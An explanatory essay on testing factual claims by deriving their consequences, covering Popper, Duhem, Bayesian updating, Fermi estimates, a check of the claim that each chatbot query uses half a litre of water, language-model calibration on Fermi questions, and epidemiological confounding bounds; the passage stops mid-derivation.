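# Testing a factual claim by what else would have to be true

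## What it means to test a claim by its consequences

If a factual claim is true, other things must be true too, or at least much more likely. These are the claim's consequences, and people who cannot check the claim itself can often check one of them. Auditors and historians have long used this method, and it now interests people who have to decide whether to trust an AI system's answers.

Suppose a tenant tells her landlord that she was away for all of January. He cannot go back and look, but he can check her water meter. She lives alone, so if she was away, the meter should hardly have moved between his readings on New Year's Day and 1 February. That lack of movement is a *consequence* of her claim, which means it must be true, or is much more likely, if the claim is true. A *consequence test* involves deriving a consequence and finding out whether it holds.

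### What a failed prediction refutes

If a claim implies a consequence and the consequence is false, the claim is false. Logicians call this form of argument *modus tollens*: if A then B; not B; therefore not A. But "if A then B" and "B" together do not establish A, because B may be true for another reason. For example, a water meter that hasn't moved is consistent with the tenant being away, but also with the tenant being at home while a plumber had the water shut off.

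The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses the example of violent video games. If the games make children aggressive, then children who play them more should behave more aggressively in the playground. But finding this correlation would not show that the games cause aggression, because it would also appear if aggressive children sought out the games, or if bullying or neglect made children both more aggressive and more likely to play them.

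The philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on this asymmetry in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). A scientist deduces predictions from a new theory, selects especially those that the current theory contradicts, and compares them with experimental results. If a prediction fails, so does the theory. If the predictions hold, the theory has passed for the time being, but Popper thought no number of successes could show that a theory is true, or even probable.

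A theory therefore has to rule something out before anyone can test it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts his favourite contrast, between Einstein's general relativity and Freud's psychoanalysis. General relativity implied a definite shift in the apparent position of stars near the sun, different from the shift that Newton's mechanics implied, and Arthur Eddington measured it during the eclipse of 1919. Popper thought that psychoanalysis ruled out no behaviour. An analyst can cite repression to explain why one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and sublimation to explain why another jumps in to save the child.

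Actual refutations are less conclusive than modus tollens suggests. Popper himself wrote that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced", and the physicist Pierre Duhem had already explained why in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. Suppose the meter shows that several thousand litres ran through the flat in January. Before the landlord calls his tenant a liar, he has to assume that the meter works, that no cistern was leaking and that no friend had borrowed her keys. He needs these *auxiliary assumptions* to get from the claim to the consequence. If X stands for all of them, he has "if A and X, then B", and from "not B" he can conclude only that A and X are not both true.

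Duhem's own example comes from optics. F. E. Neumann held that the vibrations in a ray of polarized light run parallel to the plane of polarization. O. Wiener deduced that, if so, a beam reflected from glass should interfere with the incoming beam and produce dark and light bands. He ran the experiment, and the bands did not appear. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré pointed out that someone who measured brightness by potential energy instead could keep Neumann's proposition and accept Wiener's result. Duhem compared a physicist with a failed prediction to a doctor, who has to guess where an illness lies from symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

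Popper's answer, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was that scientists may save a theory by changing an auxiliary assumption, provided that the change yields new predictions that could themselves fail. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws implied, astronomers gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, calculated where an eighth would have to be, and found Neptune in 1846. The rule is a good one, but scientists can't use it to tell in advance which change will work. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so astronomers proposed a planet called Vulcan between Mercury and the sun, but Vulcan didn't exist, and the fault lay in Newton's theory.

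### Putting numbers on the result

Probability theory offers a way to spread the blame. It works with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a belief of 50% is odds of 1 and a belief of 80% is odds of 4. The rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* derives from the axioms of probability, is a form of Bayes' theorem:

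posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe belief in the claim before the finding, and the posterior odds describe belief in it afterward. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the finding is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false.

The landlord's first test of his tenant's claim that she was away is a weak one. He has no idea whether to believe her, so he starts at 50%. He remembers walking past one evening in January and tries to recall whether her windows were dark. If she was away, he puts the chance of dark windows at 0.9, allowing for a lamp on a timer. If she was at home, he puts it at 0.6, since she might have been out for the evening or in a back room. Dark windows therefore have a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the odds from 1 to 1.5 and his belief to 60%. A lighted window has a ratio of 0.1/0.4,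 or 0.25, which lowers his belief to 20%. The table compares this test with the water meter, for which he thinks an unchanged reading would be very unlikely (0.05) if she had been living there.

| Finding | Probability if she was away | Probability if she was at home | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows dark | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Window lit | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 20% |
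| Meter still | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | 95% |
| Meter moved | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 10% |

Both consequences are equally probable if the claim is true. They differ only in the "at home" column, which people tend to forget. A consequence is poor evidence for a claim if it would probably have held even if the claim were false. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a related idea severe testing. As *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) summarizes it, passing a test lends a claim credibility if the test would very probably have exposed a flaw had there been one.

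The landlord also cannot expect the windows to move his belief in a particular direction. Before he remembers, he should expect "dark" with a probability of 75% (the average of 0.9 and 0.6) and "lit" with 25%. Dark windows would put his belief at 60% and lit windows at 20%, and the average of the two, weighted by those probabilities, is exactly 50%. He can, however, collect more findings. If they are independent of each other both when the claim is true and when it is false, their likelihood ratios multiply, so two separate evenings of dark windows give a ratio of 2.25 and a belief of 69%. The second evening adds less if the tenant might have spent both at the same friend's house.

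Modus tollens is the extreme case of Bayesian updating. If a finding has zero probability under a claim but occurs anyway, the likelihood ratio is zero, and so is the claim's posterior probability, whatever its prior was.

A calculation by the philosopher Jon Dorling, in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982), shows how this helps with Duhem's problem. Nineteenth-century astronomers found that the moon appeared to be speeding up over the long term in a way that Newton's theory, correctly calculated, did not explain. The Newtonian calculation relied on the auxiliary assumption that nothing, such as tidal friction, was changing the earth's rotation enough to matter. Dorling gives Newton's theory a prior probability of 90% and the auxiliary assumption 60%, and treats the two as independent. He also supposes that only 2% of the rivals to Newton's theory, weighted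 by how plausible astronomers found them, would have produced the effect by themselves. If the auxiliary assumption is false, some unknown influence on the earth can account for the observation under any theory, so he sets the probability of the observation to 1 in that case (leaving out a common factor for numerical precision, which cancels).

If Newton's theory is true, the observation can arise only if the auxiliary assumption is false, which has a probability of 0.4. If Newton's theory is false, the probability of the observation is 0.4 plus 2% of 0.6, or 0.412. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.97, and the theory's probability falls from 90% to 89.7%. For the auxiliary assumption, the ratio is 1 to 500, and its probability falls from 60% to about 0.3%. On these figures, the astronomers who kept Newton's theory and blamed the earth's rotation were not being dogmatic, because hardly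 any rival theory accounted for the moon's motion better, so the observation gave them almost no reason to switch.

A finding counts against a theory when rival theories account for it better. Dorling's example is Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. They improved instead, as most competing theories had led people to expect, so the failure counted heavily against Marx.

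The priors in the moon example are Dorling's guesses about what astronomers believed, but the pattern does not depend much on them. Even if the auxiliary assumption starts at 99%, it still falls further than the theory, ending at about 17% while the theory falls to 75%. Michael Strevens, in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses*, objects more fundamentally that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against those who think Duhem's problem has no solution, and he proposes a different Bayesian one. Probability theory shows which judgements the conclusion depends on, so that people can argue about them, but it does not supply those judgements.

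One of them, the probability of the finding if the claim is false, is harder to work out than it looks, because it covers every way the claim could be false, including ways nobody has thought of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, investigators can almost never calculate the part that comes from those unknown alternatives, so a posterior is normally relative to the alternatives on the list. The landlord's 95% depends on his having included the plumber among them.

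Popper would have rejected the 95% figure because he refused to call theories probable. Costa (2025) argues in *Evidence and Elimination* that the two views are closer than they seem, because the later Popper also held that scientists reject a theory only in favour of a better one. On Costa's reading, scientists reject a theory when a rival gives the data a far higher probability. This also explains why Popper disliked theories that fit everything. A theory with enough adjustable parts to fit any outcome has to spread its probability over all possible outcomes, which leaves little for the one that occurred.

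### Logical and causal consequences

The 0.9 in the example needs a justification, and the kind depends on how the consequence follows from the claim. If the tenant was away for the whole of January, she was away on 14 January. This is a logical consequence. It follows from the meaning of the words, so its probability is 1 if the claim is true. A photograph of her in her kitchen on the 14th would disprove the claim, as long as the date on the photograph is right. That is an auxiliary assumption about the evidence, and the step from claim to consequence doesn't depend on it.

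The still meter is a causal consequence. It depends on a mechanism, which is that people who live in a flat run taps and flush toilets, and it holds only under certain conditions, such as no leaks and no visitors. The size of the effect also matters, and to decide what "hardly moved" means, the landlord might use a Fermi estimate, a rough figure he gets by multiplying quantities that are easier to estimate.

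Nobody can list all the conditions a prediction depends on. *Provisoes*, by the philosopher Carl Hempel (1988), gives the example of breaking a bar magnet in two and hanging the halves side by side on long threads. The theory of magnetism leads one to expect that they will swing into a straight line. A strong draught or another magnet nearby would prevent this, and nothing in the theory rules out either one or specifies how often they occur. Hempel considered this a stronger point than Duhem's, because Duhem's physicist can deduce the prediction once he has combined all his theories. On Hempel's view, the physicist must also assume that nothing else is interfering in the case at hand.

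The practical remedy is to write the conditions down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* gives the example of economists, who state that more demand raises the price of a good under perfect competition and with supply held constant. *EvoBelief* (2026) applies the same remedy to AI agents (programs that choose and carry out actions by themselves). In its design, an agent stores each piece of knowledge in the form "when condition C holds, doing A produces Y", along with the range of cases that the evidence supports. If the agent finds that heat above about 80 °C breaks down one compound, it does not apply that finding to other compounds until it has evidence from them.

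When the claim is about a cause, as with the video games, more observations of the same correlation will not settle it. For this reason, *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026), which draws on Judea Pearl's work on causation, insists on interventions, in which somebody changes the supposed cause and sees whether the effect changes.

### External and internal tests

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given a question, it computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is finished. *Sampling* an answer means running this procedure once. Because the pick usually involves chance, two samples for the same question may disagree.

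The *overseer* is the person or other AI system that must decide whether to accept such an answer. Sometimes the overseer can look up the *ground truth*, the correct answer as known independently of the model. Often there is nothing to look up, or the answer draws on more expertise than the overseer has. Even then, an overseer who could never have produced or judged the answer may well be able to judge one of its consequences.

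An *external test* is a consequence test whose result comes from data, records or an experiment. The water meter is an example. An *internal test* compares a model's answer only with its other answers. The overseer might sample ten answers to the same question. Or the overseer might ask for the probability that a bill will pass, then for the probability that it will not, and check whether they add up to 100%. An internal test that uses a stated rule like this one, which correct answers must obey, is a *consistency check*.

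Popper made much the same distinction for theories. He listed comparing a theory's conclusions with each other, which tests its internal consistency, separately from comparing its predictions with experience. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the same point about computer simulations, which can be internally valid and still predict nature falsely if they start from a wrong assumption.

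Internal tests are easy to run and need no ground truth, which is why so much of the work on overseeing models relies on them. Their weakness is that a false claim can pass almost as often as a true one, which puts the likelihood ratio close to 1. A tenant who has invented her trip can also invent the hotel and the weather, and a model that is mistaken about a fact may base its answers to every related question on the same mistake. Suppose that a model's follow-up answers agree with its original answer 95% of the time when the original is right and 85% of the time when it is wrong. If an overseer starts out 50% confident in the original answer, agreement raises that confidence to only 53%. Disagreement is more informative and lowers it to 25%. If two answers flatly contradict each other, at least one of them is false, but the overseer, like Duhem's physicist, doesn't know which part contains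 the error.

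## Deriving a consequence and estimating its size

The landlord already had a meter to read, but with most claims somebody first has to work out what else would be true if the claim were, and roughly how much of it there would be. The steps below are one way to do that. Suppose, for example, that a man selling his café tells a buyer that it gets 600 customers a day.

1. Fix the claim's quantities, place and period. The buyer gets the owner to agree that a customer is somebody who pays at the till, and that 600 is the daily average at this one branch over the past year. Otherwise the owner can say later that he meant Saturdays in December.
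2. List what would have caused it, what it would cause, what traces it would leave and what totals it would add to. An office block next door might have caused it. It would cause queues, leave traces such as card payments and deliveries of coffee beans, and form part of the total number of people who walk down the street.
3. Choose a consequence. The buyer chooses the beans, because the supplier keeps records of them.
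4. Estimate it before looking. If two thirds of customers buy a coffee and each coffee takes 18 grams of beans, 600 customers use 7.2 kg a day, or 43 kg in a six-day week.
5. Compare the estimate with an independent figure. The supplier's invoices come to 15 kg a week, enough for about 210 customers a day.
6. Check the auxiliary assumptions before rejecting the claim. The café might have a second supplier, or sell mostly tea.

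For the last step, it helps to calculate how wrong each assumption would have to be for the claim to be true. Either fewer than a quarter of the customers buy coffee, or the café uses about 6 grams of beans per cup, or another supplier delivers 28 kg a week. The buyer can dismiss the first two based on what he knows about cafés, and he can ask about the third.

### What makes a consequence worth testing

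A queue at lunchtime would have been weak evidence that the café had 600 customers a day, because a café with 200 may well have one too, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. The bean order is a better test because it would be three times as large with 600 customers as with 200. Platt (1964), in *Strong inference*, recommended experiments in which each possible outcome would exclude, as nearly as possible, one or more of the competing hypotheses. A tester can get close to this by writing down the most likely alternative to the claim and working out the same consequence for both.

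The comparison figure should come from someone independent of the claimant. The supplier's invoices are better evidence than the café's own sales book, because the owner could have made up the sales book too. Ideally, the claimant also didn't know the figure when he made the claim. If the owner chose a number of customers to match his bean order, the invoices will fit his claim whether or not it is true.

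Testers can fool themselves in the same way, by adjusting the prediction after seeing the result. *Protocols for Observational Studies* (2024) describes a study of whether surface coal mining in Central Appalachia led to more babies with a low birth weight. The researchers expected any effect to be strongest in 1999–2011, when mining was high, and they published their plan before running the analysis. They found no significant effect for that period. (The odds ratio was 1.07 for each additional five percentage points of land disturbed by mining, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.20.) They did find one for 2012–2017, when mining had declined, with an odds ratio of 1.28. They then suggested that damage to streams and valleys takes years to reach the water supply, and a new analysis based on that explanation gave a highly significant result.

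The explanation may be right, but the researchers came up with it to fit the data, so the same data could not test it. Because the plan was public, they reported their main result as negative, although one of them admits being disappointed by it.

### Testing several consequences at once

When asked how to get from a correlation to a cause, the statistician R. A. Fisher answered, "Make your theories elaborate." William Cochran, another statistician, reported the exchange in 1965. He took Fisher to mean that researchers should think of as many different consequences of a hypothesis as they can, then plan studies to check whether each one holds. Cox and Wermuth (2015) still recommend Fisher's advice in *Design and interpretation of studies*. *Multivariate one-sided testing in matched observational studies as an adversarial game* (2018) points out that testing many consequences puts the hypothesis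 at more risk, since the failure of any one casts doubt on it.

Checking several consequences also makes it harder to explain away a mismatch by blaming one auxiliary assumption. A second bean supplier would explain the café's low bean order, but not a low order for paper cups or a low number of card payments. If all three are about a third of what 600 customers would produce, the owner needs a separate explanation for each.

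When researchers test many consequences, some will appear to hold by luck. In another study in *Protocols for Observational Studies*, researchers asked what happened to mothers and babies when 9 of Philadelphia's 19 hospitals closed their obstetric units between 1997 and 2003. They had 45 outcomes they could test, and at the usual 5% significance level, about two would look like effects even if the closures had done nothing. So they set aside a random 10% of their data and used it only to decide what to test. They had expected more Caesarean sections, but this planning sample pointed to birth injuries to the skeleton instead. They then tested that one outcome on the remaining 90% and estimated that the closures of 1997–1999 had multiplied the odds of such an injury by 1.67.

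Splitting the data removes flukes but not a bias that affects both parts equally. *Protocols for Observational Studies* illustrates this with a deliberately silly question, whether black hair affects people's health. Of 75 laboratory measurements from an American health survey, vitamin D had the strongest association with black hair. It also had the strongest association with race, because dark skin makes less vitamin D from sunlight. The link with hair disappeared once the analysis adjusted for race. A researcher who picks the consequence with the biggest effect may therefore be choosing the most biased one.

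### When missing evidence counts

A café owner who claims to serve 600 customers a day, six days a week, is claiming about 187,000 sales a year. If nobody has ever reviewed the café online, that is a reason to doubt the claim. Missing evidence counts against a claim when the evidence would probably have turned up if the claim were true.

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg discusses this kind of inference in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* sets out his conditions for such an inference to give knowledge. Some source must tend to report on such matters, reliably find things out and publish them, and have had time to do so. The person drawing the inference must have come across no report, and must be someone who would have come across one if there were one.

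In one of that paper's examples, a woman in Manhattan overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States. She rightly concludes that this is false because she has seen nothing about it in the news. In another, a white factory worker in Detroit in the 1980s hears that the police keep stopping black drivers for no good reason. He rejects this because he thinks he would have read about it in the paper. He is wrong, because his paper does not reliably cover such things. In a column for the Illinois Times, Goldberg describes a friend who refused to believe that extreme poverty had fallen sharply around the world in the past two decades, on the grounds that he would have heard about it.

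These conditions can be turned into a likelihood ratio. Suppose that, if a claim is true, a journalist has a 90% chance of finding out, the paper has a 90% chance of printing the story, and the reader has a 90% chance of seeing it. The story then has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, chance of reaching the reader, so the chance of silence is 27%. If the claim is false, silence is nearly certain. A reader who initially thought the claim was 50% likely should therefore lower that estimate to about 21%. But suppose the paper prints only one such story in ten, which is roughly the situation the Detroit worker was in without knowing it. The chance of silence is then 92% even if the claim is true, and the reader should lower the estimate only to 48%.

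### Fermi estimates and their error

The buyer's figure for the beans was a Fermi estimate, and it is useful only if he knows how far off it might be. For a product of several factors, it is convenient to express uncertainty as a factor too. If a number is uncertain by a factor of 2, there is about a two-in-three chance that the true value lies between half and double the estimate.

Suppose that an estimate multiplies four such numbers. In the worst case all four are too low by a factor of 2, and the product is too low by a factor of 16. But if the errors are independent, some will probably be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, and the errors of a sum of independent terms add in quadrature, which means squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root:

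error of the product = √(4 × (log 2)²) = 2 × log 2 = log 4

The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of 4. More generally, *n* factors that are each uncertain by a factor of *k* give a product uncertain by a factor of *k* to the power √*n*.

The errors tend to cancel only if they are independent. If one person guesses all four numbers and guesses too high every time, or takes two of them from the same faulty survey, the combined error can approach the full factor of 16.

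The largest error also tends to dominate the total. If one number in a product is uncertain by a factor of 10 and three others are each uncertain by a factor of 2, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 13. Looking up exact values for those three would only reduce this to 10. Narrowing the most uncertain number from a factor of 10 to a factor of 3 would reduce it to about 5, so it makes sense to work on that number.

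The true value has a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of 4 of the estimate, and a 95% chance of being within a factor of 16. A tester whose estimate is this uncertain learns very little if she then measures a value three times smaller. The café buyer's estimate is less uncertain. He might be unsure by a factor of 1.3 about the share of customers who buy coffee and by a factor of 1.2 about the weight of beans in a cup. Together these make his estimate uncertain by a factor of about 1.4, or 1.9 at the 95% level. The invoices were lower than his estimate by a factor of 2.9, which is too large a gap for errors in his guesses to explain.

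The buyer could have tested the claim with less work by looking at the till. If the café has one till, is open for nine hours and can serve at most one customer a minute, it cannot serve more than 540 people a day. This limit is a hard ceiling. It is better than an estimate because the buyer doesn't have to know how many people come in or what they buy. He can choose every number in the owner's favour, and if the claimed figure is still above the ceiling, the claim is false, even if his numbers were too generous.

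Published totals are often the most useful ceilings, since a part cannot be larger than the whole. But fitting under a ceiling is only weak evidence for a claim. If the owner had said 500, the till would have been no evidence that he was telling the truth.

### Does each chatbot query use a bottle of water?

A popular claim is that every question someone asks a chatbot uses half a litre of water. No user can see this happen, but people can check the claim's consequences.

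The word "uses" has to be defined first. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, distinguish direct from indirect water use. Direct use is the water that a data centre uses on its own site, mostly by evaporating it to cool the servers. Indirect use is the water that power plants use to generate the data centre's electricity. Manufacturing the chips also takes water, but the researchers leave it out of their calculation because companies publish so little about it. They also distinguish withdrawing water from consuming it. A power plant may take water from a river and put most of it back. Only the part that evaporates or otherwise leaves the local supply counts as consumption. Consumption is the natural reading here, because a bottle of water that somebody has drunk is gone.

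The place and period come from the usage figures. By mid-2025, ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, which summarizes an analysis by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. About 330 million of those came from the United States, as BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day* reports. The claim then implies a yearly total:

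2.5 billion × 0.5 litres × 365 = 456 billion litres

The messages from the United States alone would account for 60 billion litres.

For comparison, Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory produced official estimates for the Department of Energy of how much water all US data centres consumed in 2023. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, gives the figure for direct consumption as 17.4 billion gallons (66 billion litres). *Energy and water* gives the figure for indirect consumption as nearly 211 billion gallons (about 800 billion litres).

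| Messages counted | Water implied by the claim | Compared with direct use (66 billion litres) | Compared with direct and indirect use (865 billion litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ChatGPT messages | 456 billion litres | 690% | 53% |
| US messages only | 60 billion litres | 91% | 7% |

If the claim is about direct use, it is very doubtful. The top row is impossible if US data centres handled all of ChatGPT's messages, because one service cannot evaporate seven times as much water as all the data centres that run it. Data centres elsewhere probably handle some of those messages, so the bottom row matters too. In that row, ChatGPT's water use is just under the total for US data centres, but that leaves only 9% of the water for everything else they do, including email, video and banking.

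The years don't quite match either, because the water figures are for 2023 and the messages for 2025. But Li and colleagues cite the laboratory's projection that direct use will reach 150 to 280 billion litres in 2028, and even the top of that range is well below 456 billion. They also report that the data centres Google owns evaporated a little over 23 billion litres for cooling in 2023. The claim implies that ChatGPT evaporates about twenty times as much.

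If the claim includes indirect use, the official total does not refute it. ChatGPT's US messages would account for 7% of that total, which sounds high but not absurd. But a much smaller figure per message would be just as consistent with the total, so the comparison has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Electricity is a better consequence to test here. Li and colleagues' averages for Microsoft's US data centres imply that each kilowatt-hour the servers use takes about 4.2 litres of water, 0.55 on site and the rest at power plants. At half a litre each, a message would use about 0.12 kWh of electricity, and a year of ChatGPT messages would use about 108 terawatt-hours (billion kWh). A separate study they cite, based on shipments of AI chips rather than on water, projects 85 to 134 terawatt-hours for all AI worldwide in 2027. On this reading of the claim, a single chatbot was already using about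 that much in 2025. That makes the claim hard to believe, although the projection isn't a hard ceiling, and the Berkeley laboratory's projections for AI are higher, at 150 to 300 terawatt-hours in 2028 for the United States alone.

The half-litre bottle comes from Li and colleagues, who wrote that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, consumes that much water for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length responses. They defined a medium-length response as 150 to 300 words in reply to a prompt of at most about 800 words. The claim was later repeated without the "10 to 50". Their calculation starts from 0.004 kWh of server electricity per response. At the US average, each response consumes 2.2 millilitres of water on site and 14.7 at power plants, for a total of 16.9, so a bottle lasts for about 30 responses. It would last for 10 in the state of Washington and 70 in Ireland, mainly because some ways of generating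 electricity consume much more water than others. If every ChatGPT message used 16.9 millilitres, the yearly total would be about 15 billion litres instead of 456 billion.

The smaller figure is also a Fermi estimate, and Li and colleagues think it may be several times too low. They cite 0.016 kWh per response for a model about the size of GPT-3. That would raise the water use to about 68 millilitres, which is still only a seventh of a bottle.

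Figures from companies don't support the claim either. *Expert Assessment* (2025) reports Google's estimate that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps uses 0.26 millilitres of water, counting only direct use, and the French company Mistral's estimate that a 400-token answer (roughly 300 words) uses 45 millilitres, counting direct and indirect use. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) estimates that GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time, would consume 1.3 to 1.6 billion litres in 2025.

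The half-litre is not far off if it refers to water withdrawn instead of water consumed. US power plants withdraw about 44 litres for each kilowatt-hour they generate and consume about 3. With the withdrawal figure in Li and colleagues' formula, a response withdraws about 0.2 litres, and a model that used 0.010 kWh per response would withdraw half a litre. But nearly all of that water returns to its source, and people who picture an empty bottle are thinking of water consumed.

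ChatGPT has grown since these calculations. In July 2026, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* reported more than a billion active users, compared with 700 million weekly users in mid-2025. *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, from the marketing company Superlines, says that 2.5 billion messages a day is still the latest total OpenAI has disclosed. If each user sends as many messages as before, the total is now about 3.6 billion a day, and the claim implies about 650 billion litres a year. Even that may be low, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. The water totals have also changed, so anyone repeating the test for 2026 should start from the June update by Smith, Hubbard, Newkirk and their colleagues at the Berkeley laboratory (2026).

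### How well language models make Fermi estimates

An overseer who wants to test many claims will be tempted to have a language model do the estimating. Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021) proposed Fermi problems as a challenge for AI in *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*. At the time, they saw these problems as combining several unsolved ones. They collected 1,000 real questions from quizzes and olympiads and created 10,000 artificial ones of intermediate difficulty for practice. One question was how far the sea would rise if all the ice in the world melted. Researchers have since used such questions to probe false beliefs they had implanted in models.

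In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) describe language models as excellent at numerical estimation but poor at quantifying their uncertainty. Their benchmark, FermiEval, has 1,000 questions from a school science competition, with answers to the nearest power of ten. They asked models for intervals that should contain the true answer 90%, 95% or 99% of the time. On average, the 99% intervals contained it 65% of the time.

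Asking for more confidence hardly helped. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for 90% intervals, the intervals contained the answer 63% of the time. When they asked for 99% intervals, the figure was 64%. The researchers suggest that a model answers as if it were using only part of the range of answers it treats as possible, and a different part each time. If so, one remedy is to ask the same question many times and build a wider interval from the extremes of the replies. For GPT-4o mini, the researchers also calculated intervals from the probabilities it assigned to each possible answer, instead of using the intervals it stated. The 99% intervals then contained the answer 90% of the time.

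Conformal prediction, a method that corrects the intervals after the model gives them, worked best. The researchers took questions with known answers and measured how far the truth fell outside each of the model's intervals. They then found the distance that would have been enough to reach the truth on 99% of the questions, and widened every new interval by that distance at both ends. If the distance is two powers of ten, for example, an interval from 1,000 to 100,000 becomes one from 10 to 10 million. The corrected intervals contained the truth about as often as they should. The method works only if the new questions resemble the old ones, and an overseer checking an unusual claim can't assume that they do.

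There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the 65%. The main tests used small, cheap models that are far behind the best ones of late 2026, and the answer key has at least one mistake. For a sample question about how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, the key gives 10¹³. The state has an area of about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny takes up about 3.6 square centimetres, so the answer should be roughly 3 × 10¹⁴. If the key contains many such errors, some of the models' correct answers were marked wrong.

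Intervals that are too narrow can make a consequence test seriously misleading. Suppose a model predicts a consequence with a 99% interval, and the measured figure falls outside it. Taken at face value, the interval implies that such a miss has a probability of only 0.01 if the claim is true. If a miss has a probability of 0.9 when the claim is false, an overseer who gave the claim a 50% chance should now give it about 1%. But if the model's 99% intervals contain the truth only 65% of the time, a miss has a probability of 0.35 when the claim is true, and the overseer should still give the claim a 28% chance.

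## Testing health claims against population figures

Epidemiologists study how common diseases are in different groups of people, and why. They often can't run the experiment that would settle a claim. For example, they wouldn't be allowed to make a thousand people smoke for thirty years. But they usually have national counts of deaths and cancers, and they have a lot of practice working out what a claim implies for those counts.

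In *The Environment and Disease*, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill (1965) set out nine "viewpoints" to consider before concluding that an association is causal: strength, consistency across studies, specificity, the order of events in time, whether more exposure brings more disease, plausibility, coherence, experiment, and analogy with known causes. A causal claim is plausible if biologists know of a mechanism that could produce the effect. It is coherent if it does not seriously conflict with what doctors already know about the disease. For example, if smoking causes lung cancer, lung cancer should have become more common as smoking did, and should be more common in the sex that smokes more. A committee advising the US Surgeon General had found both by 1964.

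Hill was wary of relying on plausibility, because it "depends upon the biological knowledge of the day". A prize-winning nineteenth-century essayist thought it absurd for a traveller who caught typhus on an emigrant ship to blame the vermin, but lice do carry typhus. Hill was just as cautious about counting missing laboratory evidence against a claim. Arsenic causes skin cancer in people, but nobody had managed to produce skin cancer with it in another animal. Anyone who rejects a claim for lack of a mechanism assumes that biologists would have found one by now if the claim were true.

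He also refused to turn the list into rules. He wrote that none of the nine could prove or disprove a cause, and that none was required. He meant them to help people decide whether another explanation was at least as likely as cause and effect.

### How common a hidden cause would have to be

Smokers die of lung cancer at nine or ten times the rate of non-smokers. In the 1950s, the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that some people have genes that both incline them to smoke and give them lung cancer. Epidemiologists call such a hidden common cause a confounder. A critic can propose one for any association, and nobody can look for a gene that the critic has not identified. But in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues calculated how much more common such a gene would have to be among smokers than non-smokers to explain the difference in death rates.

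Suppose that smoking has no effect and that the whole difference comes from a factor X. People with X have a risk *a* of lung cancer, and people without it have a lower risk *b*. A share *p*₁ of smokers and a share *p*₀ of non-smokers have X. The average risk is then *b* + (*a* − *b*)*p*₁ for smokers and *b* + (*a* − *b*)*p*₀ for non-smokers, and smokers have *r* times the risk of non-smokers, where

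r = (b + (a − b)p₁) / (b + (a − b)p₀)

If nobody gets lung cancer without X, *b* is zero and the ratio is simply *p*₁/*p*₀. If *b* is larger than zero, it adds the same amount to the top and bottom of a fraction greater than 1, which brings the fraction closer to 1. Therefore

p₁/p₀ ≥ r

If smokers have nine times the risk of a disease entirely because of some other factor X, then X must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Since at most 100% of smokers can have X, at most one non-smoker in nine can have it.

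Suppose that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have X, and that X multiplies the risk by 20. If the risk without X is 1, smokers have an average risk of 1 + 19 × 0.9, or 18.1, and non-smokers have an average risk of 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. The ratio is only 6.2, so even this factor is too weak to produce a ratio of nine. To do that, X would have to occur in only 5.3% of non-smokers, which would make it 17 times as common among smokers.

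Fisher had some evidence for a genetic influence on smoking. Schield (1999), in *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions*, reports that smoking habits were distinctly different in 51% of Fisher's fraternal twin pairs and 24% of his identical pairs. But a gene can influence smoking without being anywhere near nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, and a gene that is twice as common can at most double smokers' risk. According to Schield, Fisher never replied.

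X must also multiply the risk of cancer by at least nine, because the average risk of smokers cannot exceed *a* and that of non-smokers cannot be less than *b*. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) combines the two conditions into a stricter one. If X is *u* times as common among smokers and multiplies the risk by *v*, the largest ratio it can produce is

uv / (u + v − 1)

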